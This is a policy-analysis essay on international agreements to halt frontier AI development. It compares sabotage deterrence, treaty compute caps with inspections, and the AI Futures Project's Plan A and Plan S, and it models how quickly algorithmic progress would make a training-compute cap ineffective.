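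The sabotage would escalate. Spies would first watch the project, and hackers or insiders might then secretly spoil its training runs. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the power supply or cooling of the data centres, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already close to this situation, since data centres are large and easy to damage. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections.

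MAIM needs no treaty, but it deters only projects that a rival can find and sabotage. The leader would face the same threat if it halted AI development at home while secretly running a project of its own.

The main difficulty is knowing when to attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one from outside. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would have to watch for indirect signs, such as chips and data centres, and could miss a breakthrough that needs few of either. They could also attack over a breakthrough that never happened. But a project that runs many thousands of AI researchers would probably need large data centres and a large staff, which would give spies many ways to learn about it.

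The threat weakens quickly if a rival misses even some projects. If it has a 70% chance of noticing a project and a 70% chance of stopping one it has noticed, it stops only 49% of them. A government that expects an enormous advantage from superintelligence may well accept those odds. Even successful sabotage only delays a project, since the victim can repair the damage and try again somewhere better protected. For the threat to hold for decades, sabotage would have to succeed every time, against sites that might be smaller, more scattered or deep underground.

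The other serious objection to threatening sabotage is the risk of escalation. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power, so a government might not believe that its rival would do it. If both governments do believe the threat, each has reason to strike early, before the other has hidden its chips or built AI that can defend them. Threats of sabotage seem more useful against a weaker country than between the two great powers, and more useful for some years than for decades.

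### An agreement with inspections

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China in charge of an executive council, which others could join later. Their draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval, under monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

Another version of the treaty text, *Article IV* on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Without such a limit, developers could keep strengthening the models they have.

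To enforce these limits, governments would find the world's AI chips and gather them in monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together anywhere else. A cluster that size cost about half a million dollars in 2025 and, running at half speed, would need about four years to reach the banned level. It would pass the lower threshold in about two weeks, so for smaller runs the system depends partly on people obeying the law. A group that secretly linked ten such clusters could reach the banned level in about five months, if it could train efficiently across them.

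The draft's ban on algorithm research also covers work that would make the rules harder to enforce. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers could report violations. Countries that refused to join would lose access to chips and the machines that make them, and would face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members would disrupt a forbidden project. The agreement keeps the other two means in reserve for use against outsiders, who are weaker than its two leading members.

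Those outsiders matter within a few years. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* cites an Epoch AI estimate that America has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. Scher and colleagues think that if nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up "likely in a couple of years".

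The agreement also needs better inspection methods than exist today. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. For example, they could install monitoring devices in data centres and build a shared facility, trusted by both sides, to check the results without revealing secrets. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors constant physical access to the chips until such a system is ready.

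If one side learned to fool the devices that monitor the agreement, Barnett suggests, both could switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it. They would lose the income from running AI, but the halt would hold. Recovering chips that have already spread widely would be much harder. Governments that expect a ban may buy and hide chips during the years of negotiation, which could weaken the agreement before it begins. They may also refuse to open military data centres to inspectors.

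A state doesn't have to break an agreement if it has an acceptable way out. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. States could withdraw earlier only in extraordinary circumstances. The MIRI draft sets no fixed period but lets its governing bodies change the limits.

### Plan A and Plan S

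The AI Futures Project thinks a deal that only forbids progress would be too fragile, so its Plan A combines inspections with continued development. The United States and China take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten reports that the necessary monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. After an initial pause, the two governments raise the permitted level of AI capability together.

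The plan lets the world's computing power grow but tries to slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Inspectors can count and guard chips, but a hidden project can copy a better algorithm. Plentiful chips would also let developers use safer methods that need more computing power. The danger is a large compute overhang if the deal breaks.

Under Plan A, each country would build its new data centres where the other could easily take or destroy them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, puts the American ones in Mongolia, next to China, and the Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapses, neither country can defend its chips abroad, but each can destroy them before the other arrives. Each side then has only a smaller stock of chips at home, in a proportion that reflects the balance before the deal. Neither keeps the computing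 power it built up during the deal, so neither has much to gain by breaking the deal to seize it.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this mutually assured compute destruction and describes it as a version of MAIM. It avoids some of MAIM's problems, because the owners destroy their own chips and the signal for doing so, an attempt to seize a data centre, is hard to miss. But it works only if each side actually destroys its chips, and a commander might hesitate to wreck equipment worth trillions of dollars over what could be a false alarm. The two countries would also keep whatever they had learned about AI, so they would resume the race with better models and fewer chips. One reader of the plan doubted that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres put in Canada because it is an easy target.

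The AI Futures Project calls a full halt Plan S, short for "Shut It All Down", and the MIRI draft is close to it. In the version its authors prefer, governments stop AI progress for at least three to five years and then resume much more slowly than in Plan A. A government that broke this deal would gain little immediately, because there would be no vast new data centres to seize and no expert-level models to run in them. Some supporters would also destroy the chip factories and the EUV machines. One of them guessed that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive the agreement.

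The dispute over which plan would last longer starts from an estimate by Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, of how likely an international deal is to break down or badly weaken. Lifland's figures are 35 to 40% in the first five years and about 50% in the first ten. They imply a yearly risk of roughly 9 to 10% in the first five years and, if the deal survives them, 4 to 5% in the next five. About half of the early risk is that the deal badly weakens rather than ends.

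Lifland suspects that Plan S would fail sooner than Plan A, because Plan A would produce AI that can help monitor and stabilise the agreement. He is not confident about this, since AI progress could also upset the balance between the two countries. His stronger argument is that if either plan collapsed after three years, researchers would have had much more help with alignment under Plan A, because they would have been using better AI. Plan A also expects the public to be more patient with a deal that brings large economic benefits.

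Supporters of Plan S reply that a simple rule is easier to keep, and inspectors can tell when somebody has broken the rule "train nothing new." Under Plan A, regulators must repeatedly decide how much more capability is safe, while companies press for more and the two governments argue about how to interpret the evidence. Each increase also brings both countries closer to a system that could give one of them a decisive advantage. Soares, who prefers Plan S, doubts that AI can do the alignment research at all, and expects people working with it to settle on wrong answers. He still sees a use for Plan A, since its failures might persuade governments to shut everything down.

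Hidden chips complicate the case for Plan S. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be tiny compared with the legal data centres of Plan A, but under Plan S it might be the most powerful in the world, because everyone else would have dismantled their chips. The supporter of dismantling replied that two governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries would be unlikely to start such a project and likely to bomb anyone else's.

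The two camps are partly measuring different things. Lifland's estimates concern how long a deal lasts, but the total delay also depends on how long it takes to build a dangerous system after the deal fails. If Plan A collapsed in its tenth year, both countries would already have AI at or near the level of top human experts, and superintelligence might follow within a few years, even with most of the chips destroyed. If the most drastic form of Plan S collapsed in the same year, with the chip industry dismantled and few chips left, superintelligence might take another 10 to 20 years. That form of Plan S is therefore better for delay alone, even if it is somewhat more likely to break, but it is also the hardest to get two governments to sign.

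## How fast do better algorithms undercut a limit on computing power?

Even a halt that binds both great powers needs a limit that inspectors can check, and most plans set that limit on training compute. How long the limit remains effective depends on how quickly better algorithms make it possible to train a dangerous model without exceeding it.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

Let D be the danger level on the day the halt begins, C the cap, and g the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. After t years the danger level is D/g^t. It reaches the cap, and the cap stops protecting anyone, after T years, where

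T = ln(D/C) / ln(g)

Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If D is 10^27, a thousand times higher, the cap lasts about 6.3 years when g is 3, 3 years when g is 10, and 1.7 years when g is 60. For the cap to last 25 years, g would have to be about 1.32 (the 25th root of 1,000), meaning the compute needed could fall by only 24% a year.

When better algorithms make a dangerous training run possible below the cap, one may not follow immediately. Someone still has to know the best methods and want to use them, and the draft treaty requires approval even for runs just below the cap. But from then on, inspectors have to recognise a dangerous project among the permitted ones without being able to rely on its size.

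The figure of 10^27 is only an assumption, since nobody knows D. It is roughly what 100,000 H100s could do in eight months at half speed. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, assumes that a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips. The system that governments fear may need far more than 10^27 FLOP, or less. With the cap at 10^24, other values give these results:

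| Assumed danger level D (FLOP) | Cap lasts, g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 | Highest g for 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years | 1.10 |
| 10^26 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years | 1.20 |
| 10^27 | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years | 1.32 |
| 10^28 | 13.3 years | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years | 1.45 |
| 10^30 | 19.9 years | 12.6 years | 6 years | 3.4 years | 1.74 |

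No combination in the table reaches 20 years. If g is 3, a cap of 10^24 lasts 25 years only if D is close to 10^36 FLOP, nearly a billion times the figure assumed above.

Governments that don't know D can't tell when their cap has failed, either. Suppose g is 3 and D is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^25 and 10^30 on a logarithmic scale. The cap is then safe for about two years. After that, the chance that it has already failed rises by almost ten percentage points a year, reaching 75% ten years after the cap is set and 100% after twelve and a half.

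### Where the estimates of g come from

To measure g, researchers compare models from different years that perform equally well, and work out how much less compute the later ones needed.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this with more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and fitted a formula of this form:

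loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (M × e^(bt))^β

Here N is the number of weights, M is the amount of training text and t is the time in years. A, B, α and β describe how loss falls as models and their training texts grow. The factors e^(at) and e^(bt) represent better algorithms, which each year make a model perform as if it had more weights and more training text. Training compute is about 6 × N × M, so the rates a and b add, and the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of g = e^(a+b) each year. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That makes g a little under 3, and between 1.8 and 5.3 across that range.

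Their data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of ability on a test index, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least compute used to reach that level. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average that favors the levels its author trusts most gives a factor of about 60, or a halving every two months. The paper forecasts a factor of about 20 for the year ahead, with an 80% chance that it will be between 2 and 200.

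A trend line drawn through so few models can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an extreme case in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, g would be 5^12, or about 244 million. Statistical fits like the one by Ho and colleagues have a different weakness, because they assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculates that this assumption could make the estimated growth several times too fast or too slow.

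A simpler check is to compare two models trained with the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used as much as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad knowledge test, which implies a g of 2 to 5. Epoch AI's best guess for g across all stages of training is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. If D is 10^27, the cap would last ten years at a g of 2 and less than two years at a g of 50.

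The highest estimates probably overstate the danger to a halt. They measure how quickly developers catch up with an ability that some model already has, and one way to catch up is distillation, which trains a new model to copy an existing one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the training compute. But D is the compute needed for a system that nobody has built, and developers can't distil a superintelligence before one exists. Distillation can't fully explain the high estimates, though, because some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

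### Gains that appear only at large scale

Algorithms may also have improved less than these figures suggest. The rate found by Ho and colleagues implies that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period. The inventions they tested together raised the small models' efficiency less than 10-fold, and adding published estimates for the rest brought the total to less than 100-fold.

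Most of the missing gains appear only in large models. Today's language models are transformers, a network design that replaced the older LSTM. In the experiments, a transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach a modest score, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. If this pattern is extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, the trend level for notable models in 2023, switching to transformers reduces the compute needed by about 350-fold. Better balancing a model's size with the amount of its training text reduces it another 3.7-fold. With everything included, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 3,360-fold, or a g of about 2.1.

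Some of that growth would not make a cap fail sooner. It came from developers getting more out of existing inventions as they built larger models, and D already assumes the best current algorithms at full size. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. As training compute grows, these models seem to become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The same finding is a reason to worry about the next big invention, whose benefit might be largest at the high capabilities that a halt is meant to prevent.

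Others think this effect distorts recent estimates only slightly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the methods of a year or so earlier, not with an LSTM. In a hypothetical example, such a comparison gives a threefold gain, which falls only to 2.5-fold when compute is held fixed.

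Experiments with more recent methods again give a low figure at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP using the public methods and texts of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed 12-fold, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. Together, these make about 44-fold in six years, or a g of 1.9. They warn that careful text selection may help large models less, and that many design changes matter mostly because they make very large training runs possible.

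| Source | Models compared | g | Life of the cap if D = 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public methods, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 11 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to large scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 9.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 6.3 years |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 3 years |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2.5 to 1.7 years |

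For a system that nobody has built, the most reasonable range for g seems to be 2 to 10. Even the lowest estimate in the table is well above 1.32.

### What the loss figures of 2026 show

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that might point to a higher g. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, puts the fall in loss at about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as much.

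This does not mean that g has risen sevenfold, because loss also falls when developers use more compute, and the figures do not separate that effect from better algorithms. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026, applied the accumulated research all at once and put its spare computing power to use. If so, the algorithms may have improved at a fairly steady pace even though the results arrived together.

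The earlier rate was also unusually low. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, because almost all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. An estimate of g based on loss alone would have missed that progress. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) puts g at about 4.5 for useful tasks such as programming but somewhat under 3 for loss.

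Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of ability do not show the same break. METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. The OpenAI data are still a reason not to rely on a g calculated from models before 2026. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

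### The size of machine that escapes monitoring

Better algorithms also limit how long a halt can hold, because they reduce the size of the machine needed to train a dangerous system until it is too small for inspectors to watch.

Under the draft treaty, the largest unmonitored cluster has 16 H100s. Running at half speed for a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, one H100 can do about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and 16 can do about 2.5 × 10^23. Replacing C with 2.5 × 10^23 in the formula for T gives the date when such a cluster could train the dangerous system within a year.

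| If D = 10^27, years until the danger level falls to | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap, 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| One year's work for 16 H100s | 7.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| One year's work for one H100 | 10.1 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The second clock therefore runs out soon after the first. Barnett thinks controls on computing power would probably no longer be feasible once someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

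Faster chips make the permitted cluster smaller and cheaper but not directly more powerful, because the draft limits performance rather than the number of chips. If the price of computing power halves every two years, in line with Moore's law, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $16,000 in 2035. Many more people could then own one, and inspectors would have more machines to find.

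A fixed budget buys about 1.41 times as much compute each year, while the compute needed falls by a factor of g, so g × 1.41 replaces g in the formula. If g is 3, it would take 5.7 years instead of 7.5 before half a million dollars could buy enough chips to train the dangerous system in a year. If g is 10, cheaper hardware shortens the wait only from 3.6 years to 3.1. A treaty that stopped the production of AI chips would slow the growth in compute per dollar.

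Small clusters can also be combined through distributed training, in which each one trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data and regularly exchanges updates with the others. With today's algorithms, a one-year training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 4,000 clusters of the permitted size and cost around $2 billion. After three years, training an equally capable model would take about 150 clusters if g is 3, and only four if g is 10.

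These numbers hold only if distant clusters work together as efficiently as a single data centre. That is hard to achieve because ordinary internet connections are much slower than the links between neighbouring chips, but a ban gives cheats a strong reason to solve the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) predicts that people evading an agreement will spread their training over many sites, so inspectors may have to watch even relatively small data centres.

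They think limiting connection speeds is promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside connection that carries only enough data to answer users' questions, far too little for training. Inspectors need physical access to enforce this, so it does not help with clusters they don't know about. For those, Barnett suggests limiting the memory such clusters may have, which would restrict the size of the models they can train, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though competent cheats could perhaps disguise it. Governments could also lower the permitted size of a cluster, but then they would have to monitor many more owners.

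### Sudden jumps

The formula assumes that the danger level falls smoothly, but progress has often come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of training text account for 88% of the gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. A jump that reduces the compute needed by a factor J shortens the time a cap holds by ln(J)/ln(g) years. If g is otherwise 3, a tenfold jump shortens it by 2.1 years.

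The most recent clear example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in many steps before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as using ten times the training compute would have. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Inspectors who looked only at pretraining would have thought the two models nearly equal.

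The change also showed in overall progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, about when reasoning models arrived, as it did before. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, however, one of four measures shows no speed-up, perhaps because its test allows only five attempts and no outside tools. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger notes that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suspects the same cause. A regulator might therefore see a jump at one company a year before it reaches another, if someone publishes the results.

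Longer inference is a particular problem for a halt because it can make existing models more capable without a new pretraining run. Suppose the strongest model in legal use took 10^26 FLOP to train and D is 10^27. One tenfold gain from better use of inference would be enough to reach D, even if nobody broke the cap. Epoch AI's list of estimates puts many individual improvements made after pretraining at between 5-fold and 30-fold. A dangerous amount of inference may need a large cluster that inspectors already watch, which offers some protection, but inspectors would have to check what models are doing as well as whether anyone is training them.

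Efficiency can jump in pretraining too. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a company that does not yet have a giant cluster, reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic's training run used roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, around half the compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and cost about $500,000. The largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored could do that much computing in under eight months. DeepSeek's training run would have used about eight times the compute the cap allows.

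The comparison is with public methods, so the best private laboratories may already have had part of this gain. Unpublished methods make a regulator's job harder, because D depends on the best algorithms anyone has. If a company secretly found a method 50 times better than the best one regulators know of, a margin that regulators believed to be 1,000-fold would be 20-fold. At a g of 3, the cap would have 2.7 years left instead of 6.3.

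A completely new approach could use up the whole margin at once. Barnett calls this possibility more speculative but thinks it could make limits on training compute obsolete.

### Lowering the cap

Repeatedly lowering the limit can offset better algorithms, and the draft treaty lets its governing bodies do this. If the limit and the danger level both fall by a factor of g each year, the ratio between them stays the same, so better algorithms don't close the gap.

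If g is 3, a cap that starts at 10^24 and is lowered to keep its thousandfold margin falls below what 16 H100s can do in a year after about 15 months, and below what a single H100 can do in a year after 3.8 years. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips, or give up the margin and let the danger level approach the cap. If they give up the margin but keep the cap just below the danger level, the limit holds until one chip can do a dangerous run in a year. With D at 10^27, that happens after 10.1 years if g is 3 and after 4.8 years if g is 10. Lowering the cap makes it last about 60% longer than leaving it at 10^24.

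Each reduction in the cap also makes the halt harder to maintain. A cap equal to what one H100 chip can compute in a year would be about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and would forbid many harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Companies and scientists who use the harmless models would object, and police would need to search offices and homes for single machines.

Regulators would also have to act before they had good evidence. If g is 10 and they review the cap every two years, the danger level falls 100-fold between reviews, so each new cap has to start at least 100 times below the current danger level. They could measure g better by testing new algorithms themselves, but that means doing some of the research they want to stop.

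A limit on loss instead of compute would avoid part of the problem. Pachocki proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements, which companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Developers could not use a better algorithm to evade such a limit, because the algorithm would lower the model's loss. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A limit on loss would have missed the difference between GPT-4o and o3. It also works only for models that developers hand over for testing, whereas a limit on chips can stop a training run before it produces a model that developers could hide.

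A cap on computing power is no longer useful once a single ordinary chip is enough. If D is 10^27, governments can delay this for 25 years only by holding g to about 1.56, which is lower than every estimate of g for language models over the past decade.

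## Would a halt slow the algorithms as well?

The calculations so far have assumed that algorithms keep improving at their usual pace during a halt. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and a halt would take away many of the chips they use. If progress fell to a quarter of its normal speed, efficiency would grow about 1.32 times a year (the fourth root of 3) instead of 3 times, and a cap set at a thousandth of the danger level would last about 25 years instead of 6.3.

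| Normal g | g at a quarter of normal speed | Life of the cap at normal speed | At half speed | At a quarter | Years until 16 H100s could train the system in a year, at a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.32 | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | 25 years | 30 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years | 14 |
| 60 | 2.78 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 7 years | 8 |

The speed of research therefore determines whether a compute cap stays effective for a few years or for decades, at least if g is normally close to 3.

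### Why research needs growing computing power

Some algorithmic inventions help only large models, so researchers without large computers may never learn how useful their inventions are. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention can look modest, or even harmful, in a small test and still transform a large model. They estimate that for models trained with about 10^16 FLOP, a very small amount, ten years of algorithmic progress may have raised efficiency only 20-fold, while Moore's law would have improved the hardware 32-fold. They conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

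Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the dependence into a formula. If A is the efficiency of the best algorithms and E is the computing power that researchers spend on experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues also apply the formula to the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. If OpenAI's spending grows as the company projects, with a slowdown after about 2028, AI reaches month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

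A halt might stop the growth of E completely. The formula then gives the time until the compute needed has fallen a thousandfold:

T = (1000^β − 1) / (β × ln(g))

With β near zero and g at 3, T is again 6.3 years. It rises to about 14 years if β is 0.2, 21 years if β is 0.3 and 56 years if β is 0.5. A freeze in computing power alone could therefore keep a cap working for several decades, but only if good ideas are getting scarce quickly. In the formula, compute is also the only limit on research. If more researchers join, or AI systems do the work, efficiency grows faster than the formula implies.

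### The AI Futures calculation

The AI Futures Model is the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress. In an online discussion in 2026, one of the forecasters who worked on it calculated what would happen if computing power stopped growing but research continued. The calculation uses the automated coder as its milestone, which the AI Futures Project defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

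| Compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

A stop in 2027 stretches the remaining three years to twelve, a fourfold slowdown, while a stop in 2029 stretches the remaining time less than twofold, from about 1.2 years to 2.2.

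The forecaster then reconstructed the result by hand. Computing power for experiments has been growing about threefold a year and the human workforce about twofold. The forecaster expects that, without very advanced AI, growth will slow to about twofold and 1.5-fold a year by 2030. Interviews and surveys suggest that ten times the experimental compute makes research about 2.5 times as fast. A hundred times as many programmers would only double its speed, or perhaps triple it if the number of researchers grew as well. On these figures, new chips raise the speed of research by 30 to 55% a year and new staff by 10 to 20%, so chips supply about 70% of the growth.

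When the supply of new chips ends, researchers can at first run as many experiments as before on the chips they already have. They fall behind only as they miss out on the chips they would have received. The pace of algorithmic progress gradually falls towards 30% of what it would have been, averaging about half over the first twelve years. Training runs also stop growing, which roughly halves overall progress again, for a fourfold slowdown in total.

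An early stop matters so much because researchers would keep their chips, and each year of waiting gives them more. By 2029 they could have up to nine times as many as in 2027. They would also be only about 14 months from the automated coder, so a halt then would deprive them of little of the growth they needed to reach it.

Estimates of how long a compute cap lasts should use this result's twofold slowdown in algorithms rather than its fourfold slowdown in AI as a whole. The cap already stops training runs from growing, and the cap-lifetime formula counts only algorithmic progress. The cap's life also depends on how soon research slows. Suppose the pace of research declines smoothly towards 30% of normal and averages 50% over twelve years. A cap that would have lasted 6.3 years then lasts about 13, but one that would have lasted 3 years lasts only about 4, because it fails before the shortage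 of chips has slowed research much.

With the same estimates, the formula from Whitfill and colleagues gives a λ of about 0.4 if ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the speed. If experimental compute has been growing threefold a year, a g of 3 implies that β is also about 0.4, and the cap would last about 34 years under a freeze on chips. A g of 10 implies a β of only 0.19, and the cap would last about 6 years. If algorithms have been improving very fast, ideas cannot have been getting much harder to find, so a freeze helps less in the case where the danger is greatest.

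The fourfold figure is uncertain for two further reasons. The calculation used settings under which the automated coder arrives in 2030, but the AI Futures Project later reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast to mid-2028. On that forecast, a stop at the start of 2027 would come only about 18 months before the milestone, closer to the late stop in the table than to the early one. The model is also sensitive to its inputs. Changing just one of its 33 parameters could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

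Governments could slow algorithmic progress sooner by cutting the number of chips available to researchers instead of only stopping its growth. Another forecaster roughly estimates that human researchers would work about half as fast with a fifth of their present computing power. By that rule, slowing them to a quarter of their normal speed would require cutting their computing power about 25-fold. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues could plausibly achieve this, because it would let big data centres keep running existing models but restrict experiments with new ones.

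### What researchers could have discovered with few chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives much less reason to expect a slowdown. It looks at 36 inventions used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or the earlier models behind them. For each invention, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train every model for the original paper. Where the paper gave enough detail, Barnett also worked out how fast the hardware was.

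Many of the inventions took little computation to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at half speed could repeat them in less than a day. Nine of the 36 inventions needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these nine needed many chips at once, though. One method for spreading a model over many chips required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

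Barnett then counted how many of these inventions would have been possible under various caps. Limiting researchers to the total compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting them to the hardware capacity of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps by themselves are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states. At least half of these inventions could have been developed on clusters of up to 16 H100s, which the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

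These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett asks whether researchers could have made a discovery at all, while the AI Futures calculation concerns how quickly discoveries arrive. Published papers mostly leave out the experiments that failed. If a laboratory tries twenty ideas for each one that works, a shortage of chips slows it down even when the successful experiment is small. Barnett acknowledges this, and adds that confirming that an invention works in large models often takes much more compute than the original paper used.

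The count also weights every invention equally, although the switch to transformers supplied most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Anyone with a few chips could have invented the transformer, but its full value appeared only in models far larger than those in the original paper.

The compute used to develop new algorithms has also risen, by about 2.5-fold a year among inventions that needed a significant amount of it. If that continues, the typical invention of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps near those levels may slow progress, so a halt may hold back future inventions more than it would have held back past ones.

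On the other hand, researchers would adapt, for example by stopping unpromising experiments earlier and looking for methods that suit small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as training compute keeps up with them, so capabilities eventually level off once compute stops growing. But it also suggests another explanation for the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers may have invented algorithms that favour large models because they were building larger and larger models. If so, a halt would lead them to look for different algorithms, and they might make faster progress on small models than the record suggests, which is the kind of progress that would weaken a halt most.

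Algorithmic progress would most likely slow only a little in the first years, while researchers still have ideas they can test with little compute, and slow more as those ideas run out. For the first decade, it seems more reasonable to assume half the normal speed than a quarter, unless governments also cut the existing stock of chips or restrict the research itself.

### Banning the research

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes into the most detail about what such limits would cover. It restricts work on:

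- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train across scattered clusters or otherwise avoid the compute limits
- better methods of making AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

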